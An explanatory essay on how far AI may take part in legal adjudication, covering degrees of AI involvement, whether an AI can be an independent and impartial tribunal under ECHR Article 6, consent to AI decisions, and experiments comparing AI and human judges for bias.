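# Measurable limits on AI authority in legal adjudication

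## What is adjudication, and at which points can AI enter it?

In adjudication, a neutral body hears the parties to a dispute about legal rights or duties and makes a binding decision. That body may be a state court, a specialised employment or tax tribunal, or an arbitrator whom two companies chose in their contract. The word "tribunal" covers any of these that has legal power to adjudicate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Justice*, the AI governance specialist Turbék describes two ways AI is already used in this work: judges draft procedural documents with large language models, and risk-assessment instruments inform decisions on whether to detain a defendant before trial.

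Some official decisions about people's rights are not adjudication. When a tax office sets a bill, it makes a binding decision about a legal duty. But the office is one side of the relationship, since it collects the tax, opens the file on its own initiative, and carries out a policy. It isn't expected to act as a neutral third party between the taxpayer and the state. If the taxpayer objects and the office doesn't change its decision, the taxpayer can go to court, where adjudication begins. A tax office can therefore let software compute millions of assessments, because a court will hear the people who object. If a court automated its own decisions in the same way, people who objected could only appeal to a higher court.

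In a private settlement, the parties end the dispute themselves, often for a sum somewhere between their positions, and nobody rules on who was right. A mediator may help them but cannot impose a result. An online shop's refund bot likewise proposes a settlement, since the customer can refuse its offer and sue.

### The stages of a case

Countries divide the work differently, but most contested cases pass through roughly the same stages.

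| Stage | Who decides what in a civil case | Who decides what in a criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The claimant decides whether to sue; court staff check the form and the fee | A prosecutor, usually after a police investigation, decides whether to charge |
| Case management | A judge or court officer sets the timetable and narrows the issues | A judge fixes dates and deals with preliminary objections |
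| Pre-trial orders | A judge may freeze assets or order a party to hand over documents | A judge or magistrate decides between release and detention |
| Hearing and evidence | The parties bring the evidence; the judge rules on what counts | Prosecution and defence present evidence, or the presiding judge leads the questioning |
| Judgment or verdict | A judge, or in some American cases a jury, decides who wins | A judge, a jury, or a panel of judges and lay members decides on guilt |
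| Remedy or sentence | The judge orders payment or some other remedy | Usually the judge, within limits that a statute sets |
| Appeal | Higher judges review the decision, often only for legal error | Higher judges do the same; many countries restrict appeals against an acquittal |

Civil and criminal cases differ most in the harm a mistake can do. A civil case usually moves money or property between private parties, and in common-law countries such as England and the United States the claimant wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case the state prosecutes a person who may go to prison, so it has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A court can also detain the defendant long before the verdict, after a short hearing and with little information.

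Many civil cases never reach a hearing because the defendant does not answer. The court can then enter a default judgment, which gives the claimant what the claim asks for once someone has checked that the papers meet the statutory requirements. This still counts as adjudication because the defendant had the chance to respond and did not take it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts in the United States review millions of default judgments a year, and that the manual review is slow and prone to error. Much of courts' work is therefore checking documents, where AI is easiest to fit in.

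### The degrees of involvement

AI can play a part in a dispute before the dispute reaches court. In *Artificial Intelligence and law*, a white paper for Germany's national AI platform, Rostalski and Janal sort legal AI by who uses it and how autonomous it is: self-help tools for private people, drafting and research tools for law firms, support for courts, and, at the most autonomous end, a "robot judge" that handles simple cases by itself. By the time a claim reaches court, a chatbot may have written it and a lawyer's software may have estimated its chances of success. One prediction program, CaseCruncher Alpha, beat lawyers in a week-long contest in 2017 by correctly predicting the outcomes of 86.6 per cent of a set of insurance disputes. However, predicting a decision is different from making one, and a program can predict well without hearing a witness or applying a rule.

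Inside the court, it is useful to distinguish uses of AI by how much they contribute to the decision, from organising files to deciding alone. An invented case illustrates the steps. A joiner fits shelves in a bookshop and sends an invoice for 4,000 euros. The owner refuses to pay because two of the shelves have sagged. The joiner blames the weight of the books and sues. The case file contains a contract, a signed delivery note, some photographs and sixty emails.

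At the lowest degree, AI handles chores before the trial and after the decision. A chatbot on the court's website points the joiner to the right form, and software opens a file and checks that the fee has arrived. Once the judge has decided, another program puts the text into the court's template, adds the addresses and removes names for publication. The judge still does all the judging, but the chores can cause harm. If the software rejects the claim as incomplete and the joiner gives up, no judge ever sees the claim.

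Next, software can organise the material while the judge works on the case. It makes the scanned delivery note searchable, puts the emails in date order and transcribes the hearing. It adds nothing to the file, and the judge still reads what is there. A transcription error could do damage, but people at the hearing can correct the text as it appears.

Summaries are different because the system chooses what to leave out. Suppose it condenses the sixty emails to one page and omits one, sent nine days after the joiner finished, in which the owner complained about the sagging. In several countries, a business buyer that fails to report a defect promptly loses its remedies. A judge who relied on the summary would find no complaint and might well order payment in full, even though every sentence in the summary could be true. The judge still hears both sides, weighs the evidence and writes the judgment,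 but works from a record that the system has shortened.

A system can also detect features that nobody had noticed. It might estimate from the photographs how far the shelves bend, flag an edited image, or find earlier decisions on similar facts. Some proposals go further and would have software look for signs of lying in a witness's fleeting facial expressions. The judge then has something like an expert's report and must decide how far to believe it, perhaps without the knowledge to test it. Sentencing databases could bring this degree of involvement to criminal courts. Rostalski and Janal describe a version in which a judge with a theft case filters past judgments by the value of the stolen item, whether the defendant confessed, and any earlier convictions, then compares the sentences.

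At the next degree, the judge asks about the case itself, such as whether the bookshop keeps its rights over the defects when its owner complained after nine days. Answering requires applying law to facts, which is the centre of the judge's own job, and the judge has to check both the legal rule and the facts used in the answer. This is easier when the answer cites the document it relies on. If the bookshop had never replied and the joiner wanted a default judgment, the court would have to check whether the joiner's papers met the statutory requirements. Worledge and colleagues designed an assistant for this kind of review with courthouse attorneys and judges, and tested it in a controlled study with 66 law students. On requirements that call for long searches through documents, AI help cut errors by up to 62 per cent and time by up to 34 per cent compared with working unaided. These are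 the study's best results, though a busy courthouse might gain more because its staff have less time and fewer resources than the students had. Checking papers against a statutory requirement is also a narrower task than deciding whether a shelf was defective.

AI can also draft the whole judgment, including the facts, the law, the reasons, and an order that the bookshop pay, say, 3,200 euros after a deduction for the two bad shelves. It could also offer three versions and mark the one least likely to be overturned on appeal. The judge may sign, edit or discard any of them. Formally the judge decides everything, but in practice may contribute only a signature, and some legal scholars argue that this kind of human review turns into rubber-stamping over time.

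The end point is full automation, in which the system takes in the papers, fixes the sum and issues an order that the joiner can enforce, and a judge appears only if a party appeals. Small parts of this process are already automated. In the Online Civil Money Claims service in England and Wales, an algorithm sets the instalments when a defendant admits a debt and asks for time to pay, though a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Germany* reports that German courts reject automated judicial decisions and limit AI to support work such as transcription and anonymisation.

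### Automated decisions and AI advice

An automated decision takes effect without a human deciding the individual case. AI advice is any output, such as a score, summary, answer or draft, that goes to a human who formally decides. The distinction doesn't depend on how sophisticated the system is. Software that rejects the joiner's claim because a box on the form is empty makes an automated decision, even though this is about the simplest task on the scale. A system gives advice when it writes a judgment for a judge to sign, even if the draft is flawless.

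When AI gives advice, lawyers and engineers often say there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve the AI's output, or can change it, before it takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, notes that computer scientists also use the phrase for people who label training examples, a very different task from reviewing a judgment. In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many lawyers read it as requiring a human in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight, which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* treats as a structurally different kind of involvement.

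In the invoice example, a judge who does nothing blocks the order if it needs a judge's signature to take effect, but lets it through if it goes out at midnight unless a judge intervenes. In the second case, the decision is automated unless the judge looked at the case and chose to let the order go out. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article on the AI Act, uses a stricter sense of "in the loop" for courts, in which the judge reviews each output and decides whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it.

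### Risk scores and language models

Most AI advice on the substance of a case comes from one of two kinds of tool. A risk score estimates the likelihood of an event, such as a defendant missing a court date or committing a new offence. In a simple version, the developer uses records of past defendants and what they went on to do to work out how much weight to give items such as age, earlier convictions and missed hearings. For a new defendant, the tool adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a probability or a risk category. If the tool is accurate, an estimate of 30 per cent means that about 30 in 100 people with similar records reoffend, but it cannot identify which 30. COMPAS, used in American states including Wisconsin and Florida, calculates the likelihood of reoffending, and courts consider its results when deciding on pre-trial detention, probation and early release.

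A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text. Its developers train it to predict what comes next in vast amounts of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Unlike a risk score, which covers only the event its developer built it to predict, a language model can take almost any question and return a summary, an answer or a judgment in the proper style.

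Risk scores and draft judgments also go wrong in different ways. Researchers can compare a score with what people later did, but they cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if free. No later event can confirm a draft judgment, and two competent judges may disagree about the same case. Mistakes in a draft can also be hard to spot, since an invented precedent reads just like a real one. A language model may give a different answer when the judge rewords the question, whereas a fixed formula always returns the same number for the same data. With both kinds of system, it is hard to see how they reach their results. Rostalski and Janal note that defendants, and even judges, usually cannot tell how COMPAS arrives at a result or whether it contains an error.

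### Limits on the task and limits on influence

A court can limit what an AI system does or how much its output affects the outcome of cases. "AI may sort the emails but may not draft the reasons" is a limit on the task, and an administrator can largely check compliance from the court's installed software and the logs of its use. "AI advice may change the outcome in no more than one invoice case in fifty" is a limit on influence. Checking it requires knowing what the judges would have decided without the advice, which an ordinary case file doesn't record.

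A risk tool's accuracy does not determine its effect on judges' decisions, because judges can ignore an accurate tool or follow a bad one. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, therefore separates how well a tool predicts, how it compares with human prediction, and how its recommendations affect judges' decisions. Dyevre concludes that, on the evidence so far, AI decision aids have had at most modest effects on pre-trial and sentencing decisions, though there are substantial gaps in knowledge about how the response varies between judges and settings. This is some reassurance about risk scores, but it carries over poorly to language models, because a score is probably easier for a judge to set aside than a finished judgment.

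The degree of an AI system's involvement also doesn't settle how much it influences the decision. A judge may receive a complete draft but take very little from it after reading all sixty emails and rewriting the reasons. But a judge who receives only the one-page summary and misses the owner's complaint has let the system decide the case, without breaking any rule against AI drafting. Limits on which tasks AI may do work best where a court can hand over a whole job, such as transcription, and keep another, such as hearing the witnesses, entirely for the judge. They work badly where both contribute to the same task, as when a judge and a language model pass a draft back and forth.

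Turbék recommends a limit of each kind. AI outputs should never be binding determinations, and the reasons for every decision should be the judge's own intellectual product. A judge who signs the AI's draft in the joiner's case without reading it keeps to the first limit, because the signature gives the order its force, but breaks the second, because the reasons are not the judge's own.

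## Can an AI be an independent and impartial tribunal?

The usual tests come from two treaties. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone facing a criminal charge or a dispute over civil rights and obligations the right to a fair and public hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets this article. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, has almost the same wording but also requires the tribunal to be competent. Neither treaty explicitly requires a judge to be human, presumably because the drafters never imagined a judge who wasn't.

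Independence is freedom from control by the government, the parties or anybody else. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), the criteria are how a tribunal's members get their posts, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the body appears independent.

The European Court of Human Rights applies a subjective and an objective test of impartiality. The subjective test is whether the particular judge is biased, and the court presumes she is not unless someone proves otherwise. The objective test is whether the tribunal offers enough guarantees to rule out legitimate doubt about its impartiality. A judge whose brother owns the claimant company fails the objective test even if she would have decided fairly.

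A tribunal is "established by law" if national law provides for its existence and it follows the rules on how judges are appointed and who sits in each case.

### Which AI has to pass the tests

These requirements bind the tribunal, not everyone who takes part in a case. A public prosecutor, for example, does not have to be independent or impartial in the sense of Article 6. Whether the requirements apply to an AI therefore depends on its role. If it decides the joiner's claim against the bookshop by itself, it is the tribunal and must pass every test. If the joiner uses it to write the claim, it can be as one-sided as a lawyer, because the bookshop can answer and a judge hears both sides. If it summarises the emails or drafts the judgment, it assists the judge. The treaties contain no separate test for assistants, but a judge can hardly decide impartially on a summary that favours one side,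 so the assistant has to be neutral too.

It is unclear how far Article 6 limits AI assistance to human judges. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2024), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, doubted that a tribunal stops being independent and impartial merely because AI informs a human's decision. Six months later, in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) raised the opposite worry that if a machine cannot be an independent and impartial tribunal, every decision informed by machine learning might breach Article 6, and the article might need softening. That reading seems too strict, because judges have always relied on clerks and expert witnesses, who are not tribunals either.

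Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division of the English High Court, draws the line between assistance and influence in *Without Fear or Favour* (2026). She accepts AI for translating, managing documents and summarising, but warns that an attractive formulation can narrow the judge's own analysis before the judge has reasoned the case through. In her view, independence includes freedom from such hidden dependencies as well as from direct pressure. But even a summary of the joiner's emails can influence the outcome by what it omits, so the type of task does not reliably separate assistance from influence.

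The joiner may also have written the claim with the same language model that the court uses to summarise it. Under Strasbourg case law, doubts about impartiality can arise when a judge has both advised and judged in the same case. A fresh copy of the model with no access to the joiner's chat is not quite in that position. But experiments can check whether a model tends to favour arguments written in its own style, and if it does, the bookshop has a fair complaint.

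### Established by law

A parliament could meet much of this requirement by passing a statute, and Vos assumed in 2025 that some legislatures would eventually authorise machines to take some part in judicial decisions. Without a statute, a court that let software decide small claims on the basis of an internal memo would fairly clearly fail the requirement. In *Ezgeta v. Croatia* (2017), the Strasbourg court found a violation because a court administrator had conducted proceedings without authority under national law, and the software would lack that authority too.

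In some countries an ordinary statute might not be enough to let an AI decide cases. The Australian constitution requires a jury for federal offences tried on indictment, and Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, finds it hard to imagine a machine as a jury. The American law professor Eugene Volokh, who is otherwise friendly to AI judges, reads Article III of the United States Constitution as providing for human judges.

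A statute would also have to specify which AI decides. The Strasbourg court found violations when a Greek court substituted a judge on the day of the hearing, and when a Serbian bench sat with fewer members than the law required. It has also held that the procedures for appointing judges cannot be left to internal practice. If a supplier replaces one version of a model with another, the next day's cases may have a different decider, possibly without anyone outside the company knowing.

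An irregularity breaches the right to a tribunal established by law only if it is grave enough to undermine the right itself. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this test since *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), which concerned a justice minister's irregular appointments to a new court of appeal. A patch that corrects a date format would presumably not be that serious, but replacing the model with one trained differently is closer to appointing a new judge. The law could name the approved version, set a public procedure for changing it, and require a record of which version decided each case.

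### Independence

The usual safeguards for judges grew out of attempts to control them. Sharp traces the English safeguards through a 1346 oath, in which judges swore to take no gifts from the parties, and the 1701 Act of Settlement, which stopped the Crown from dismissing judges at will. An AI has an advantage here because it needs no salary, has no career to protect, and does not fear threats. In a 2025 survey that Sharp cites, more than ten per cent of judges in half of the European judiciaries surveyed had experienced intimidation or threats.

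With an AI, however, the pressure can go to the people who control it.

| Form of control | Typical safeguard for a human judge | What can go wrong with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Public legal education, then appointment on merit | The developer chooses the data, what to leave out and which answers to reward |
| Ownership | Nobody owns a judge, and an oath binds her to the law | A private company owns the system and has its own commercial interests |
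| Updates | Secure tenure, so that the government cannot replace her after an unwelcome ruling | The supplier can change the system without the court noticing |
| Payment | Protection against the government cutting her pay over a decision | A ministry buys the system and may value speed and low cost above a fair hearing |

This matters even if nobody acts improperly. Sharp points out that a model procured by the executive may reflect the executive's priorities, and that one optimised for speed and settlement may give too little weight to a public hearing. She calls the end state "system capture", in which a court looks independent but depends on technology that it cannot inspect, challenge or control. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, contrasts judges, who have sworn an oath, with the owners of AI, a handful of mainly American corporations that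 have no duty of loyalty to the United Kingdom and are there to make money.

Vos argues more broadly that machines can only mimic independence because their programming and learning always determine their response. He concedes that upbringing and education shape humans too, but answers that the words "independent and impartial" have always allowed for this in humans. That answer mostly restates his conclusion. A better distinction is that a supplier can keep adjusting a model for as long as the court uses it, whereas a judge's parents and teachers cannot directly alter her mind after her appointment.

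A court could, though, limit continuing control over a model by running a frozen copy on its own machines, under a custodian whom the government cannot dismiss, and changing it only by a public procedure. The choices the developer made in training would remain, as would dependence on the ministry's budget, but human courts depend on that budget too. Sharp cites a parliamentary finding that funding for the courts service in England and Wales was 21 per cent lower in real terms in 2019–20 than in 2010–11, and she regards scarce resources as a subtle pressure on independence.

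The scale of possible tampering is harder to fix. Bribing a judge corrupts only that judge's cases, but someone who altered the instructions of a national small-claims AI could tilt thousands of decisions at once, each by too little for any one party to notice.

### Impartiality

The subjective test fits an AI badly because a program has no relatives and no shares in the claimant company. One could say that it passes, or that the test has nothing to examine. The presumption that a judge is impartial is also hard to apply to an AI. It makes sense for a person who has taken an oath, has worked for years in public view and has a reputation to lose. For a new program, it would be more reasonable to require the developer or the court to show impartiality by testing. Vos noted in August 2026 that most countries had neither built dedicated judicial models nor tested them for reliability and bias.

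The objective test applies well to AI because it concerns guarantees and appearances. If a customer sues the company that supplies the court's AI, that AI cannot hear the case, just as a judge with ties to the company could not. The court would need a human or another company's system. Training data raises other doubts. Sharp warns that a model trained on historic legal material may reproduce historic inequities. Suppose landlords won most past eviction cases partly because their tenants had no lawyers. A model trained on those results might treat a tenant's defence as weak because earlier tenants who raised it without a lawyer lost.

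A tester can check an AI for bias by giving it the same case twice, changing only the name of a party, and comparing the answers. This is harder to do with a human judge, who would remember the first file. The test can reveal a bias that no single judgment would show, but a good average result does not prove that the system treated a particular party fairly.

Public trust matters here because a tribunal must also appear impartial. *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* (Botsford, 2026) reports that Lord Reed, President of the UK Supreme Court, called AI a "public trust" issue for the courts. But public unease would not by itself settle the legal question, since the objective test requires doubts to have some justification. An objection based only on a dislike of machines would probably fail, whereas an objection that the other side's supplier built the machine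 might well succeed.

### The case that an AI could qualify

The most direct argument for accepting an AI as a judge is that judges should be assessed by their results. Volokh made this argument in "Chief Justice Robots" (*Duke Law Journal*, 2019). He proposed a contest in which expert evaluators compare a program's work with that of humans. If the program can write judicial opinions that persuade the evaluators as well as human judges' opinions do, he would accept it as a judge, regardless of how it works internally. He reasoned that we accept human judges in much the same way, since we cannot see inside their heads either.

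But persuasion is a risky measure. In the joiner's case, a polished judgment that never mentioned the owner's complaint would persuade any panel that had not read the sixty emails. Sharp's warning that "fluency is not truth" applies here. The organisers could give the panel the whole file, which would make the contest slower and much fairer. Some cases would still have no single right answer. Vos's examples are sentencing and deciding whether to excuse a party that has broken a procedural rule. Experts may find a harsh decision and a lenient one equally persuasive in such cases, so the contest shows only that the program can write a defensible judgment. That may be enough, because appeal courts often require no more of a human judge.

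Supporters also point out that human judges can be biased without knowing it, and that their published reasons may not be their real ones. Vos, who opposes imposing machine decisions on anyone, still warns against holding AI to a different standard when courts already accept deficiencies and risks in humans. The comparison is fair on bias, and only experiments can show which is less biased. Humans and AI are also closer on opacity than critics allow. Sharp says that an explanation a language model generates afterwards is not necessarily the reason for its output, and the same could be said of people. Written reasons still give the losing party something to challenge on appeal, and an AI's reasons can serve that purpose if a court can check them against the evidence and the law.

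Consistency also matters. If two joiners with the same contract and the same sagging shelves get different results because they had different judges, one of them has a grievance. In 2024, Vos reported a conference speaker's explanation that Chinese judges use AI partly to keep judgments consistent in comparable cases. A single system used everywhere would make results depend less on which judge hears a case. But it would also repeat its mistakes everywhere, and the consistency would be lost if courts used several systems. Vos asks what should happen when two machines reach opposite answers. He adds that, in experiments in some countries, machines produced equally compelling reasons for a yes and for a no. He also fears that the law would stop developing if machines made all the decisions.

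These arguments make it plausible that an AI could one day satisfy the impartiality tests for some kinds of case. They give much less support to the claim that it could be independent. Even a perfectly impartial program is under someone's control, and good past results do not show what its owner will do with it in an important case to which the government is a party.

### The case that it cannot

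One objection is that legal reasoning differs in kind from finding patterns. A judge follows a rule because she accepts that it binds her. A system that has learned from past judgments may act in line with the rule without accepting it as binding. The difference would show when unforeseen facts arise. Suppose the bookshop owner took nine days to complain because she had spent eight of them in hospital. A judge would ask what the duty to complain promptly is for, and whether the delay harmed the joiner. She would also draw on her own experience of illness and of shopkeepers to decide whether to believe the owner. On this view, more data and computing power will not remove this difference, because the system has no stake in the community whose rules it applies.

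The best reply is that this objection confuses how a judge thinks with how well she judges. If a system handles the hospital case as well as good judges do, and does the same with cases nobody had anticipated, it is hard to say what the missing commitment would have added. Claims that AI cannot do some piece of legal work also tend to become outdated quickly. The objection does not fit the treaty tests very well either. The Strasbourg court examines appointments, tenure, outside pressure and signs of bias, but has no test for whether a judge truly understands. The objection is stronger under the Covenant, which requires a competent tribunal, and strongest where a case depends on live witnesses.

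Another objection is that a judge must be someone who can answer for the decision. In Sharp's account, judges answer through open hearings, public reasons, appeals, ethical rules and discipline. An AI court could have hearings, reasons and appeals, but a program cannot be disciplined because it has no career to lose and feels no shame. Human judges' accountability is also limited, however. The Strasbourg court accepts rules that shield them from being sued, provided that people harmed by a decision have other reasonable ways to protect their rights, and an honest mistake usually has no consequence for a judge beyond a reversal on appeal. The law could also make a named official responsible for an AI's decisions. But an official who answers for 50,000 decisions without having read any of them is accountable only in the way a factory manager is, which is less than parties expect from the person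 who hears them.

The argument from dignity holds that anyone who takes away a person's home or liberty should be able to grasp what the loss means and should have to face the person who suffers it. Merely processing that person, however accurately, shows them less respect. Vos makes a similar argument when he stresses that machines cannot feel empathy, show mercy, laugh or cry. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, put the point most firmly in a *Daily Telegraph* article of June 2026. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his view that judging depends on impression and on moral and emotional response as well as logic, and that AI cannot empathise with people's "failings and their follies". He accepts AI for handling large volumes of material, especially in complex fraud cases, but wants judges to check its output for moral sensitivity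 as well as accuracy.

Empathy is an awkward basis for a claim about impartiality. English judges promise justice "without fear or favour, affection or ill will", and the objective test is meant to guard against a judge who feels more for one party than for the other. Vos has conceded that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of even a child custody decision. Waiting two years for a hearing is also undignified. The dignity argument is strongest in sentencing, where the court condemns a person in the name of the community, and weak when the task is to calculate interest on an unpaid invoice. If it supports a right to a human judge, that right would rest on respect for persons more than on the words "independent and impartial", and legislators might have to legislate for it separately. Vos has asked whether people need further rights beyond Article 6.

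Sumption also predicts that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human. Other judges make different guesses about public attitudes. Briggs thinks the average taxpayer may be happy for a robot to decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human when liberty, a home, access to children or financial ruin is at stake. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) expects younger people to be less hostile to machine decisions than his audience of judges. Briggs sensibly concludes that where to draw the line between human and machine decisions is a "democratic question", which judges should not settle for everyone else. He thinks the line may move over time.

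Under current law, the strongest arguments against an AI tribunal concern its independence and the lack of a statute. The objections about understanding and empathy may be good reasons for a legislature to keep human judges, but they are harder to base on Article 6.

### Consent and waiver

Vos has become more sceptical over time. In 2024 he was not sure that Article 6 protected human decision-making, because AI decisions might one day be demonstrably fair and impartial. In 2025 he thought an AI was "probably not" an independent or impartial tribunal, though he could see both sides. By August 2026 he was saying that an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledged that some disagree. His practical position no longer depends on whether an AI can be such a tribunal. He regards human decisions in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases as so deeply rooted in the British constitution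 that only legislation could remove them, and he rejects machine-made judicial decisions unless the parties give free and fully informed consent.

He sees no objection in principle to AI arbitration between competent commercial parties who consent to it. His example is the American Arbitration Association, a private arbitration body, which in December 2025 announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes of modest value that can be settled on documents alone. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews it. Even with consent, the loser may be able to resist enforcement, because the New York Convention, the treaty that makes arbitral awards enforceable abroad, lets a court refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. Nobody yet knows how courts will treat awards made by AI.

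Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, reached a similar conclusion from the case law on waiver, the voluntary giving up of a right. In a speech reported in November (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*), he said that informed and voluntary waiver already has a "recognised place" under Article 6, so parties might agree to let AI determine a particular class of dispute. He put serious criminal proceedings in a very different category. Sales goes further than Vos in one respect, since he can also imagine AI making some first decisions, subject to review by a human court.

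The Strasbourg court requires a waiver to be free, lawful and unequivocal, with safeguards that match the importance of the right. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has gone further and described the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal as absolute. This creates a difficulty for Vos's position. Parties who accept an AI would give up only a human judge if the AI could be independent and impartial. Vos believes it cannot, so on his view they also give up independence and impartiality, and some of the law suggests that the state may not simply let them.

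The more practical worry is whether consent would be freely given. The American legal scholar Frank Pasquale objects that poor litigants would be pressed to sign away their fair-trial rights. No one would need to threaten them. Suppose the court offers the joiner a free AI decision by Friday or a human judge in eighteen months, with a fee and perhaps a lawyer to pay. A large building firm could wait, but the joiner, who has already bought the timber, might not be able to. Vos describes the same choice as an attraction, because litigants may well prefer a decision in minutes, at little or no cost, to waiting months or years. In April 2026 he predicted that agreement to machine decisions would "rapidly become automatic", in which case it is hard to see how it would stay fully informed.

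In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted private arbitration, because she could not otherwise compete professionally. The arbitration therefore had to offer the guarantees of Article 6. By the same reasoning, a clause in a tenancy agreement or employment contract should not count as consent to an AI judge if the tenant or worker had no real alternative. A defendant in custody who could go home sooner by accepting a machine's verdict would be under even more pressure to agree.

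The reply to Pasquale is that poor litigants already lose their rights in practice when they cannot afford to sue or cannot wait for a judgment. For some of them, a quick AI decision would be better than none. This is a serious argument for offering AI decisions as an extra option, but it does not excuse the state for letting human courts become too slow or expensive for anyone to choose. Consent would mean more if both parties had to agree after the dispute arose and refusing carried no extra fee or delay. A court could partly measure how free the choice is by publishing the waiting time and cost of each route and recording who chooses which. If nearly everyone with a lawyer chose the judge and nearly everyone without one chose the AI, the consent forms would be poor evidence of free choice.

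## Do AI decision-makers behave neutrally when tested?

Only experiments can show whether AI is less biased than human judges. One such experiment is to swap the parties' names. In a joiner's claim against a bookshop, a tester could also describe the joiner as an immigrant, put the bookshop's argument first, reword the question, or run the identical file twenty times. None of this should make a legal difference, so a neutral decision-maker would reach the same result every time.

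If a party loses more often when given a foreign name, the system is biased against a group. A system that gives different results for the same case file favours nobody in particular, but its decisions depend partly on chance. Tests in which one side writes better are harder to interpret, because a party with better arguments should probably win somewhat more often. A program that always ruled for the claimant would pass all these tests, so a good experiment also changes something that should matter, such as a precedent, and checks that the result changes accordingly.

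### The human baseline

Human judges fail some of these tests. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) collects several findings. In one experiment, numbers rolled on rigged dice raised or lowered sentences for identical facts, an effect called anchoring. Another study found that judges favour members of their own ethnic group. In asylum cases, granting one claim made judges less likely to grant the next. Israeli parole boards ruled favourably in about 65 per cent of cases right after a food break and in almost none just before the next one, though the order of cases may explain part of the pattern.

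Sympathy can affect how judges answer even a pure question of law. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, researchers describe asking judges whether a city jail could strip-search every new inmate. Judges were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, even though they knew the ruling would apply to all inmates.

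Bail decisions can depend heavily on who the judge is. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to recommend releasing a defendant without cash bail. They set aside the decisions that no simple model could explain, which were 2 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the magistrate. A short series of questions about matters such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations then reproduced 75 to 100 per cent of each magistrate's remaining decisions. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the magistrates refused this kind of release in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would also score well.

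Individual magistrates decided similar cases the same way 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55 per cent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. An AI that treated similar cases alike would improve on this, but it might miss things the magistrates knew. When the researchers checked a sample of the unexplained decisions against the hearing records and charging forms, every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or details the database did not contain.

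### The Posner experiments

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has compared AI with human judges by reusing experiments that other researchers had run on judges. In one of these, Spamann and Kloehn (2016), *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a war-crimes appeal, lightly modified from a real case at an international tribunal, with briefs that focused on a single issue of law. The case's four versions varied whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with a weak precedent and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would have more effect than the defendant's character.

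*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The judges' decisions were linked to sympathy but not strongly to the precedent, while the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the four versions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Like the students, it responded strongly to the precedent and not to sympathy. The researchers tried several ways of prompting it to behave more like the human judges, but none worked.

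The other experiment tested whether judges follow the law on which state's rules govern a car accident. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each with realistic materials. The eight versions of the case varied where the lawsuit was heard (Wyoming or South Dakota), where the accident happened and both parties lived (Kansas and Nebraska respectively, or the reverse), and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. The state where the case was heard determined whether the judge had to apply a fixed rule, which selects the law of the place of the accident, or a flexible standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

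The law had at best a weak effect on the judges' decisions, and sympathy had no detectable effect. Spamann and Klerman (2023) add in a summary that the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs, and that those who should have used the flexible standard tended to apply the old fixed rule. In an April 2026 lecture reported by UChicago News, Posner said that AI models given the same kind of problem applied the governing rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while the human judges sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. This comparison counts any departure from the governing law as an error, but under a flexible standard some of those departures may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

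Posner does not conclude that AI is the better judge. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks that judging has never been purely mechanical and that judges are right to draw on experience and social context. *Judge AI* suggests that whether AI would judge better depends less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for.

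This doubt is more about good judging than impartiality. The defendant's likeable character was legally irrelevant in the war-crimes case, so by the standards of a fair tribunal the judges' behaviour looks suspect, rather than the AI's. The evidence that judges temper law with sympathy is also weak, because it comes from only about eight judges for each version of the case, and the larger experiment found no such effect.

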